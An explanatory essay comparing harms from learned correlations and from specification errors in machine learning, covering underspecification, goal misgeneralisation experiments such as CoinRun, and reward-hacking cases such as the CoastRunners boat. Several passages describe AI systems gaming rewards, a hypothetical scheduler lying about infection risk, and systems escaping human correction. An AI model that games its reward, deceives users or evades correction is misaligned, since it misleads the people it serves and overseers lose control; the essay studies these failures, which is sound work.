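# Harms from learned correlations and harms from specification errors in machine learning

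## Coded rules, chosen targets and learned behaviour

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To sort photographs of animals, a programmer can write rules for telling one animal from another. Or the programmer can collect labelled photographs, called training data, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Most of what people now call AI comes from training, often with some hand-written rules around it.

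Machine learning systems can harm people through specification errors or learned correlations. The specification is everything the developers state on purpose: coded rules, input features (the facts about each case that the model receives), the target to predict, the reward to earn, and any written instructions. It contains an error, such as a bad rule or a poorly chosen target, if following it exactly produces something the developers did not want or should not have wanted. A learned correlation is a pattern in the training data that the model came to rely on without anyone having specified it.

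If most of the danger comes from the rules and targets people write, careful drafting and review should remove much of it. But even a flawless objective offers limited protection against harmful behaviour that models learn from data, so if that is the main source of danger, more of the effort should go into testing the trained model.

### From a wish to a working system

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, distinguish three specifications of any task. The ideal specification fully describes what the designer wants, but it is hypothetical because hardly anyone could write it. In their example, the designer wants a robot to move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a misplaced mug.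 The revealed specification is what the robot does.

Engineers call such a formula an objective function. It usually measures how badly the model is doing, and training lowers that number. For systems that take a series of actions, engineers more often use a reward, a score that training raises. Both are typically proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. Even ordinary image recognition uses a proxy. The designer wants a model that classifies any image correctly, but the formula counts mistakes on one set of images.

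*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) traces errors that enter through the data, between the formula and the behaviour. One source of error is the sample, which may be lopsided. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States and 1% from China. Classifiers trained on it did worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in photographs from Pakistan or India. Another source is the choice of what to measure. Police records contain arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes, and the same amount of crime produces more arrests where police patrol more heavily.

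Training then keeps whatever patterns reduce the error. Often many patterns would reduce it equally well, which is called underspecification, and the data do not determine which of them the model will use. That depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, cite research suggesting a bias towards simple decision rules, which can lead a model to treat trivial details as relevant.

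Last, the model goes to work on cases that may differ from its training data. This difference is distribution shift, and it often decides whether a bad pattern does any damage. (Some harm at this end of the chain belongs to neither kind of error. Suresh and Guttag mention tools that predict whether a defendant will offend again, which courts may use for a different purpose, to help set the length of a sentence.)

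### Cows, camels and calves

Developers might train a model to tell cows from camels using 500 photographs of each. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand. Of the camels, 475 stand on sand and 25 on grass. The developers label every picture correctly and set the training procedure to make as few mistakes as possible. A model that uses only the ground, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, gets 950 of the 1,000 right, or 95%. The developers neither specified this rule nor ruled it out. If a model that uses the animals' outlines also gets 950 right, the two have the same training score, and a training method biased towards simple rules may well produce the model that uses the ground.

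Ordinary testing does not expose the problem. Suppose the developers set aside 200 of the photographs at random and test the model on those. It gets about 190 right, because the test photographs have the same mix of backgrounds as the rest. A farmer then installs the model on a farm with 200 cows, half of them standing on sand. The model recognises the 100 cows on grass but mistakes the 100 on sand for camels. Its accuracy on cows has dropped from 95% to 50% because more of them are standing on sand.

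A coded rule is an instruction that the system executes as written, with no learning involved. An example is "no animal under one metre tall is a cow". If 20 of the farm's 200 cattle are calves below that height, the rule misses all 20, whether they stand on grass or sand, and it makes the same mistake on every other farm. Anyone who has seen a calf can find the fault by reading the line of code. In real software, a bad line can go unread for years among a million others, but a reader who reaches it can understand it. The ground rule has no such line, because it exists only as an arrangement of the model's internal numbers. Recital 12 of the EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction by excluding software "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons" from the definition of an AI system.

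In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image-tagging service failed to detect cows pictured on a beach. They also measured the effect of a change of place, using pictures from 20 motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19% of pictures wrong at camera sites it had trained on and 41% wrong at new sites in the same region. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new sites, so background scenery cannot be the whole explanation.

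Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the cows and camels into a thought experiment, and added a numerical case that shows why training favours such patterns. A quantity X₁ helps to cause an outcome Y, and Y in turn causes X₂:

- X₁ = random noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + random noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + random noise with variance 1

A model that predicts Y from both quantities and minimises squared error on the training data gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, the cause, X₁, gets a weight of about 0.09 and the effect, X₂, about 0.91. If something later disturbs X₂, as a move to sandy ground disturbs the link between cows and grass, the predictions go wrong. A model that used only X₁, with a weight of 1, would have been less accurate in training but unaffected by the disturbance.

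Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose comparing data from several sources. If 80% of one country's cows stand on grass and 90% of another's, the variation suggests that the background is unreliable. The variation can be small. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the example into a synthetic test in which animal and background match 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in three datasets, and the background signal is a hundred times stronger than the animal's.

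Larger models still have this problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 misleading cues from the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images. For example, a model may see an umbrella and report rain even though the sun is visible. The researchers then generated new images containing each cue. OpenAI's later model o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly but only 50% of questions about the new images, where random guessing would score 41%. These results show that the weakness exists but are little guide to how common it is, because the researchers confirmed such a cue in about 1% of the 11,225 mistakes they started from. The models they tested are now old, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *SPELUNKA* (2026) still describe models that combine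 vision and language as prone to such errors.

### The disputed middle

The height rule is a human error that involves no learning, and the ground rule is learned behaviour that no one specified. A poor proxy combines a human choice with learning, which makes it the disputed case. People choose a target or reward that leaves out something they care about, and a model learns to meet it.

Amazon's experimental tool for screening job applicants shows why the two kinds of harm are hard to separate. The company trained it on the résumés of people it had hired in the past, and the tool rated new applicants from one to five stars. After several months, engineers discovered that it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner treat this as a possible misspecification, because the designers wanted strong candidates but set a target of candidates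 who resembled earlier hires. Bell and Wang cite the same tool as a model that learned a harmful correlation. Both descriptions fit, because the designers chose the target but the tool learned to lower these ratings without anyone writing a rule about women.

Suresh and Guttag offer a partial test: whether more data of the same kind would help. More data can make up for too few examples but can't correct a bad target. In their illustration, an engineer finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, collects more pictures of women, and sees it improve. A colleague tries the same fix on a model that rates job candidates, but it doesn't improve, because its labels are human ratings that already disadvantage women. By this test the cow classifier has a data problem, which several hundred more photographs of cows on sand should reduce. Amazon's tool seems more likely to have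 a bad target, since more résumés from the same hiring record would carry the same pattern. Suresh and Guttag warn, however, that one system can have several faults at once.

Whether a harm counts as a specification error also depends on how "specification" is defined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, counts flawed training data as a flaw in the specification, so even the cow photographs could count as a specification error. If the specification covers only what developers state on purpose, an accidental mix of backgrounds falls outside it. The same paper acknowledges that its categories of cause "may not be clearly separable", and some critics have the same doubt about the whole division between learned correlations and specification errors.

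### Correlations that are true and unwanted

The ground rule relies on a real regularity, since cows do mostly stand on grass. An unintended correlation need not be statistically false. In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is one that is not causal, but arises by chance or because a third factor drives both quantities. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Moonlight does not cause tides, but both follow the phase of the moon, so a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well even though the correlation is spurious by this definition.

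Machine learning researchers seldom keep to that definition. Bell and Wang analysed 65 papers and found four other grounds on which researchers object to a correlation:

- **Relevance:** it has nothing to do with the task.
- **Generalisability:** it does not hold in new data.
- **Human-likeness:** a person doing the task would not use it.
- **Harmfulness:** it causes social or ethical harm.

All four objections can apply to a single case. A model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on a metal token that technicians placed on the patient, and the token's position differed slightly between hospitals. In other cases, only some of the objections apply. Online abuse often mentions minority groups, so a filter that learns this connection has learned something accurate, but it will also flag harmless messages containing the word "gay". Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018,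 as Suresh and Guttag note, so an image search for "CEO" that reproduced this figure would be accurate. Better data cannot settle whether the search should reproduce it, because that is a question about values.

Even the objection about new data depends on where someone thinks the correlation should hold, because, as Bell and Wang point out, no correlation holds in every imaginable setting. On farms with only green pasture, the ground rule would find cows well. Such shortcuts can also contribute to a model's ordinary performance. When Yang and colleagues trained one model on examples of misleading cues, its accuracy on cues it had not seen before rose from 35% to 78%, but its overall performance fell by 14%.

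Errors are harder to count when behaviour is learned. An auditor can compare a coded rule with what its author meant, but to call a learned pattern an error, the auditor needs a standard that the developers may never have stated.

### Two routes to misalignment

Researchers who study advanced AI make a similar division under other names when they discuss misalignment, in which a model acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen.

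Goal misspecification occurs when the goal that a developer or user gives the model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers grew more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. This is close to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the stated reward in a way its designers did not want. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the old location, whereas the cow classifier simply gives wrong answers. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when the specification is correct.

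The two routes, misspecification and misgeneralisation, cover only two of the three cases. Misspecification corresponds to chosen targets, the disputed middle case, and misgeneralisation corresponds to learned behaviour that nobody specified. Neither covers coded rules, because both concern goals that a model acquires through training. Bengio and colleagues present both routes without ranking them.

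### Measures for a comparison

How these harms rank depends on what one measures. The number of people harmed and the severity of the harm both matter. So does time to discovery, since an error that goes unnoticed for years keeps harming more people. A reviewer could catch the height rule before anyone installs the system, but the ground rule may stay hidden until the system encounters a cow on sand.

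Harm is easy to bound if someone can state a limit to it in advance. The height rule can affect only animals under a metre tall. To state a limit for the ground rule, someone would have to know that the rule exists and where people use the model.

A programmer can delete a line of code in a minute, but correcting a learned pattern may require new data and retraining. Neither repair undoes harm that has already happened. Under the EU's AI Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one criterion for assessing risk is whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". Outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as such.

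The remaining measure is the worst case, the greatest harm that each kind of error could plausibly cause, however rarely. A ranking by worst case can be the reverse of one based on the record so far. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a possible result of misspecified goals, and also of misgeneralised goals even if the specification was perfect.

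## The case that learned correlations are the greater danger

People who consider learned correlations the greater danger argue that a system can be harmful even when developers specify and reward exactly what they want, so no amount of careful drafting would remove this possibility. A correct specification, they argue, does not settle what a model learns, and ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that learned the intended behaviour from one that learned something else. They add that a model can stay competent while it pursues the wrong goal, and that developers can't find the mistake by reading the specification because nobody wrote that goal down.

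Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they warn that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares stated the first premise, "You don't get what you train for," on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

An older, technical version of the argument appears in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes outer alignment, which means making the stated objective match what the programmers want, from inner alignment, which means making the objective that the trained model pursues match the stated one. In its example, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in those mazes, so in a new maze with blue doors and some red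 objects, the agent may head for either. The programmers wrote the right reward, so rereading it would not reveal the problem.

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that search through possible plans for the ones that best meet an internal objective, and they wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous models of this kind. They thought developers might have to solve both problems, and did not rank them. The case for ranking learned correlations as the greater danger adds a further argument, that writing a better objective can close the gap between what developers want and what they specify, but would not close the gap between the objective they specify and the one the model learns.

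### Two models with the same score

The first two premises rest on underspecification. Suppose a training procedure chooses a model f using data from a distribution P. The model's risk is its average loss on such data:

R_P(f) = average of ℓ(f(X), Y) over cases (X, Y) drawn from P

Here ℓ measures how wrong the answer f(X) is when the right answer is Y. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with similarly low risk. This matters when two of those models, f₁ and f₂, behave differently on some other distribution Q:

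- R_P(f₁) ≈ R_P(f₂)
- R_Q(f₁) is much lower than R_Q(f₂)

A procedure that selects models only by their risk on P doesn't favor f₁. Which model it produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as a network's random initial weights. As with the cow photographs, test data drawn from P won't distinguish the two models.

Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights by watching Alice choose. Her true preferences give each flight a score of −1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant looks for any set of weights that reproduces her choices, and happens to settle on +1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and +2 for flying at night.

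| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Price 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| First | Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First | Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Price 8, non-stop, night | −11 | 10 |
| Second | Price 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second | Price 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

The same flight ranks first under both sets of weights each time, so the assistant's training score is perfect. Now suppose Alice can choose between two non-stop flights, one by day at a price of 3 and one at night at a price of 9. Alice scores them −3 and −12, but the assistant scores them 3 and 11, so it books the expensive night flight. Alice gave it no false information, but in both training choices the only non-stop flight left at night, and her dislike of stops outweighed everything else.

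This differs from Arjovsky and colleagues' numerical example, in which a model put most of its weight on an effect instead of a cause. The effect was unreliable, but using it lowered the training error, so any good training method would have used it. D'Amour and colleagues call that a structural failure and expect it to recur each time someone trains the model. In an underspecified case, a model without the fault would have scored just as well, and a second training run might produce such a model.

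### Running the same training again

D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, and changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

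They found something similar in language when they trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All the versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how much they relied on stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a version's answers and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who trained one version and checked only its accuracy would not have known how much it relied on stereotypes.

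The medical results were less clear. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied in accuracy on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain, though D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

In one of their simulations, they generated an epidemic from a standard set of equations and fitted those same equations to its early weeks, so the specification was exactly right. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long people stay infectious. The early data can be used to estimate only that difference, not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 days, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population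 infected at once and the second with under 5%. Even with the right equations, the forecast depended on where the fitting procedure started.

These experiments date from 2020, and the models are long out of use. The experiments also probably understate the range of possible outcomes, since changing the seed samples only a few of the models that would fit the data. However, they show uneven accuracy, while the third premise concerns models that remain good at something other than what their developers wanted.

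### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the coin experiment mentioned earlier. The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Software generates a new layout for each level, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't work. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

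The trained agent reliably reached the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places within its reach, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles. It had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, so it had been touching coins only by accident.

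When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The original failure fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation: in a new setting, a model is capable of the intended task but does not do it, and behaves consistently with some other goal. "Capable" means that a little further training or prompting would produce good performance. "Goal" describes the model's behaviour and does not require a desire or plan inside the model. Langosco and colleagues offer a statistical version, which compares how probable the model's path would be if it were heading for some target with how probable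 it would be if it were following a fixed routine. A model shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns a low reward and its path fits a target better than a routine.

The failure also occurs outside games, in language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values. Each example showed the model requesting those values from the user before answering. The instructions told it to give the answer once it had all the values. When given 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?", even though the problem had no unknown values.

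Competence can make such a failure more harmful. In another of their cases, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and scored far below an agent moving at random. It kept following the partner even though it could observe the penalties. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an incompetent system can cause accidents, while one that capably pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

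CoinRun also bears on the fourth premise, that there is nothing to read. The agent had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who examined only the estimates might conclude that the agent wanted to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times that it got there. The two parts had learned different proxies, and neither was the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a model's internal numbers to a string of DNA, and, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, hold that engineers know even less about how those numbers produce behaviour than biologists know about genes. (Whether researchers can find such goals by other means is a separate dispute.)

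### Colour, shape and chance

In CoinRun, learning to "move right" was at least an understandable mistake. In a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. On its face, this suggests that these agents respond to colour more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined that interpretation by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. The first 100 shared the same goal and training procedure and differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting values and the mazes it trained on. Most of them preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose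 the line, while others still chose the gem.

The likely cause is the way the agents received images. A digital picture stores red, green and blue as three separate grids of numbers, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent could find a yellow line equally well with either. Only agents that happened to rely on the green grid would later head for green lines. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only about 56% of the variation in a related choice between colour and shape.

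Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one both navigated competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Nobody could repeat a full-scale training run of a leading model 512 times to look for such exceptions. But the mazes are very simple, and photographs rarely contain the pure colours that caused this ambiguity, so the rate of about 1 in 500 can't be applied to larger systems.

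### What earlier training leaves behind

Developers usually train a modern model in several stages, each with its own objective. If a goal from an early stage can survive a later one, even a faultless final objective won't fully determine what the model does. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small mazes where the goal was an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of them on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in all. They put every agent in 276 test environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that did not appear in any agent's training.

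The agents showed largely consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although their training had not required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as chess ratings summarise players' results. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would get about half.

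After the second stage of training, the agents still valued features of the first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. They came to value a feature more if both goals shared it, and that shared feature limited how much they came to value the features that were new in the second goal.

Brown and Young then built a method, called latent policy gradients, that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It describes an agent with ten numbers, w, where the full network has 4.8 million. An object with features φ has a value v, which determines how likely the agent is to reach it when the alternative is to reach nothing:

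- v = φ · Sw
- probability = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

The matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others. Training on a goal changes w until the goal's value reaches a fixed target.

A simplified case shows how an old goal survives. Suppose that all features gain value equally fast, nothing spills over, and the target is 4, which corresponds to a 98% chance of reaching the goal. An agent first trains on red crosses, so red and cross each rise from 0 to 2. It then trains on black crosses, which already have a value of 2 because of their shape. They need only 2 more, so black and cross each gain 1.

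| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black crosses only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The second and third agents perform equally well on black crosses, so a test with only black crosses would not distinguish them. Given a red cross and a black cross, the second agent would usually choose the red one, although its latest training rewarded only black crosses.

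Brown and Young fitted 57 settings to 298 agents, a larger group that included some trained with distracting objects. The method predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training even when it had been fitted only to agents with one stage. It did worse when it considered only the last stage, but nearly as well when it ignored the order of the stages, so the order seems to matter less than the list of goals.

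This evidence supports the first premise but weakens the overall case, because behaviour that nobody specified is less dangerous if developers can predict it from the training history. So far the prediction works for one type of network in toy mazes, with a short list of features that the researchers knew in advance. They also trained each agent with a single seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that the seed can change the preference.

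### The analogy with evolution

Advocates of this argument often appeal to human evolution. Hubinger and colleagues compare natural selection to the training procedure and genetic fitness to the stated objective. Selection produced human brains, but those brains pursue aims other than having as many copies of one's genes as possible, and some people decide to have no children. Langosco and colleagues add that people tend to care more about proxies such as food and love than about the number of their descendants, and that many such proxies are simpler to pursue than the original goal. Yudkowsky made the point years earlier in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he asks why evolution would create brains that invent condoms.

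Soares predicts from the analogy that the helpfulness of today's AI will fail to carry over once AI has far more options. A small difference between what people wanted and what was good for them became a large one after they developed the technology to satisfy their tastes directly. The taste for sugar and fat that had led our ancestors to eat well then led to Oreos and Doritos.

*Evolution Solved Alignment* objects that human intelligence enormously increased our genetic success, which is evolution's own standard, when a serious mismatch should have led to extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, that people have accepted every technology offering more of what they like, including those that allow sex without reproduction. They think people might one day give up their genomes in exchange for longer and healthier lives.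 That may be right, but it is a forecast about humans, so it can't be evidence for a forecast about AI.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* raises a deeper problem for the analogy with evolution. If fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait, evolution never had an objective for people to depart from. The analogy then has nothing that corresponds to the correct specification, which is the part the argument needs most.

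Unlike evolution, developers can also deliberately put a model in unusual situations, see what it does, and change the training. A breeder who selects friendly dogs may be a closer comparison. Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that nobody can test in advance the most important change, when a system gains enough power to escape correction, because any test would either be unconvincing or carry the same risk.

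Hubinger and colleagues did not expect the evolution analogy to survive "intense scrutiny" and offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist. It can hardly support more than that, because one case cannot show how likely the mismatch is. CoinRun demonstrates the same possibility without any claims about evolution.

### Knowing what to vary

The main objection to the argument is that varied training data may prevent the problem, as some of the same experiments that support the argument suggest. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels removed much of the problem. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It was trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and in longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training in 100-step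 episodes fixed this. If varied data reliably has this effect, learned correlations look like an ordinary engineering problem, and large developers have very varied data.

The reply is that someone has to know what to vary. CoinRun was designed to test whether agents cope with new levels, so its levels already differed in many ways, but the coin's position was not one of them. The remedy was obvious once the agent had failed, but before that the coin's position was one of many things that happened to stay the same. In the monster game, the agent itself created the unfamiliar situation by destroying the monsters. Varying the right feature only a little may not be enough either. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within an area around one corner of a maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

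Another approach is to change the training method. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, reports that an agent using a different algorithm learned to go for the coin after the coin had moved, without further information about rewards. But it did so by continuing to learn in the changed levels, so it had to encounter the change first.

Nobody knows how often the problem arises in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and they suggest measuring how often a model fails when someone changes a condition that stayed fixed in training. Many of these conditions are too familiar to notice, such as cheap clean water in rich countries or the absence of a major world war. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alice always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video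 call, but the scheduler argues for the restaurant and even lies about the risk of infection. Its developers could have prevented this by including a few video calls in the training data, but in 2019 they would have needed some reason to think of it.

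## The case that specification errors are the greater danger

In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and he starves because his food turns to gold too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same mistake in AI the "King Midas problem". People give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about, and the machine achieves exactly that objective. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Russell's modern version, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its millions of candidate drugs.

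People who consider specification errors the greater danger argue that these errors affect more cases. A wrong reward pushes every training run in the same wrong direction, and a wrong coded rule applies to every case it covers, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a faulty formula to demand welfare repayments. By contrast, the cow classifier failed only on cows that stood on sand, and the copies of a model that D'Amour and colleagues trained did not all have the same faults. People who hold this view also argue that optimisation makes specification errors worse, because a more capable system is better at finding ways to score highly without doing what the designer intended. Progress that might stop models from relying on crude shortcuts would therefore increase this danger.

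### A boat that never finishes the race

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and used it as the reward.

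The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

The CoastRunners agent was reward hacking, because it scored highly on a reward that was wrongly specified. It did so without any change in its surroundings, whereas the CoinRun agent had the right reward and earned little of it once the coin had moved.

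Victoria Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviour specification gaming and compiled a long list of examples. In one that Thorstad describes, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of one face of the red brick. The robot turned the red brick over instead of stacking it. People do similar things. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

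Not every imperfect reward leads to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Alexander Pan and others, who deliberately wrote flawed rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five. They also describe cases in which hacking began suddenly. A developer who checked the system early would have been reassured, because the stated and true rewards rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the stated one kept rising.

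### What happens to the part left out

A reward can go wrong just because it omits something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

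Suppose a farmer has a robot that can use ten units of effort. The farmer cares about this year's harvest, which is easy to weigh, and the health of the soil, which nobody measures. Putting m units into the harvest and u units into the soil is worth √m + √u to the farmer, so effort on each has diminishing returns. The robot's reward includes only the harvest term, √m.

| Effort on harvest | Effort on soil | Robot's reward | Value to the farmer |
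|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

As the robot increases its effort on the harvest from 2 units to 5, the reward and the farmer's value both rise, and the reward seems to work. Beyond 5 units, the reward keeps rising but the farmer's value falls, and beyond 8 the farmer is worse off than at the start. The robot continues to 10 because moving any remaining effort from the soil to the harvest could produce a little more harvest.

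In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same reasoning to prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the reward omits ends up at its lowest possible value.

Effort on the soil can't go below zero, so the farmer's loss has a limit. But the robot might also be able to strip nutrients out of the soil to raise the harvest. A second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward will eventually push the overall value to the person below any given level. The conditions are, roughly, that moving the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns satisfy the first condition, given some technical assumptions.

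The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for the first two, which are easier to measure. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same thing happens with every other pair of the four attributes, so choosing a different pair would not have avoided the problem.

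### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Designers could respond by putting more into the reward. Skalse and colleagues investigated how good a proxy has to be before improving it can never make things worse. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by the average total reward J that each one earns. Two rewards are hackable if they disagree about some pair of policies, π and π′:

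- J₁(π) < J₁(π′)
- J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the reward is unhackable relative to the owner's values, meaning that no plan with a higher reward leaves fewer rooms clean. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

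Even the better of these rewards stops being safe once the robot can choose at random what to clean. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with a probability of 0.9. On average, it earns 0.9 and the owner gets 1.9 clean rooms. If it always cleans only the attic, it earns 1 and the owner gets 1 clean room, so the robot earns more for the worse plan.

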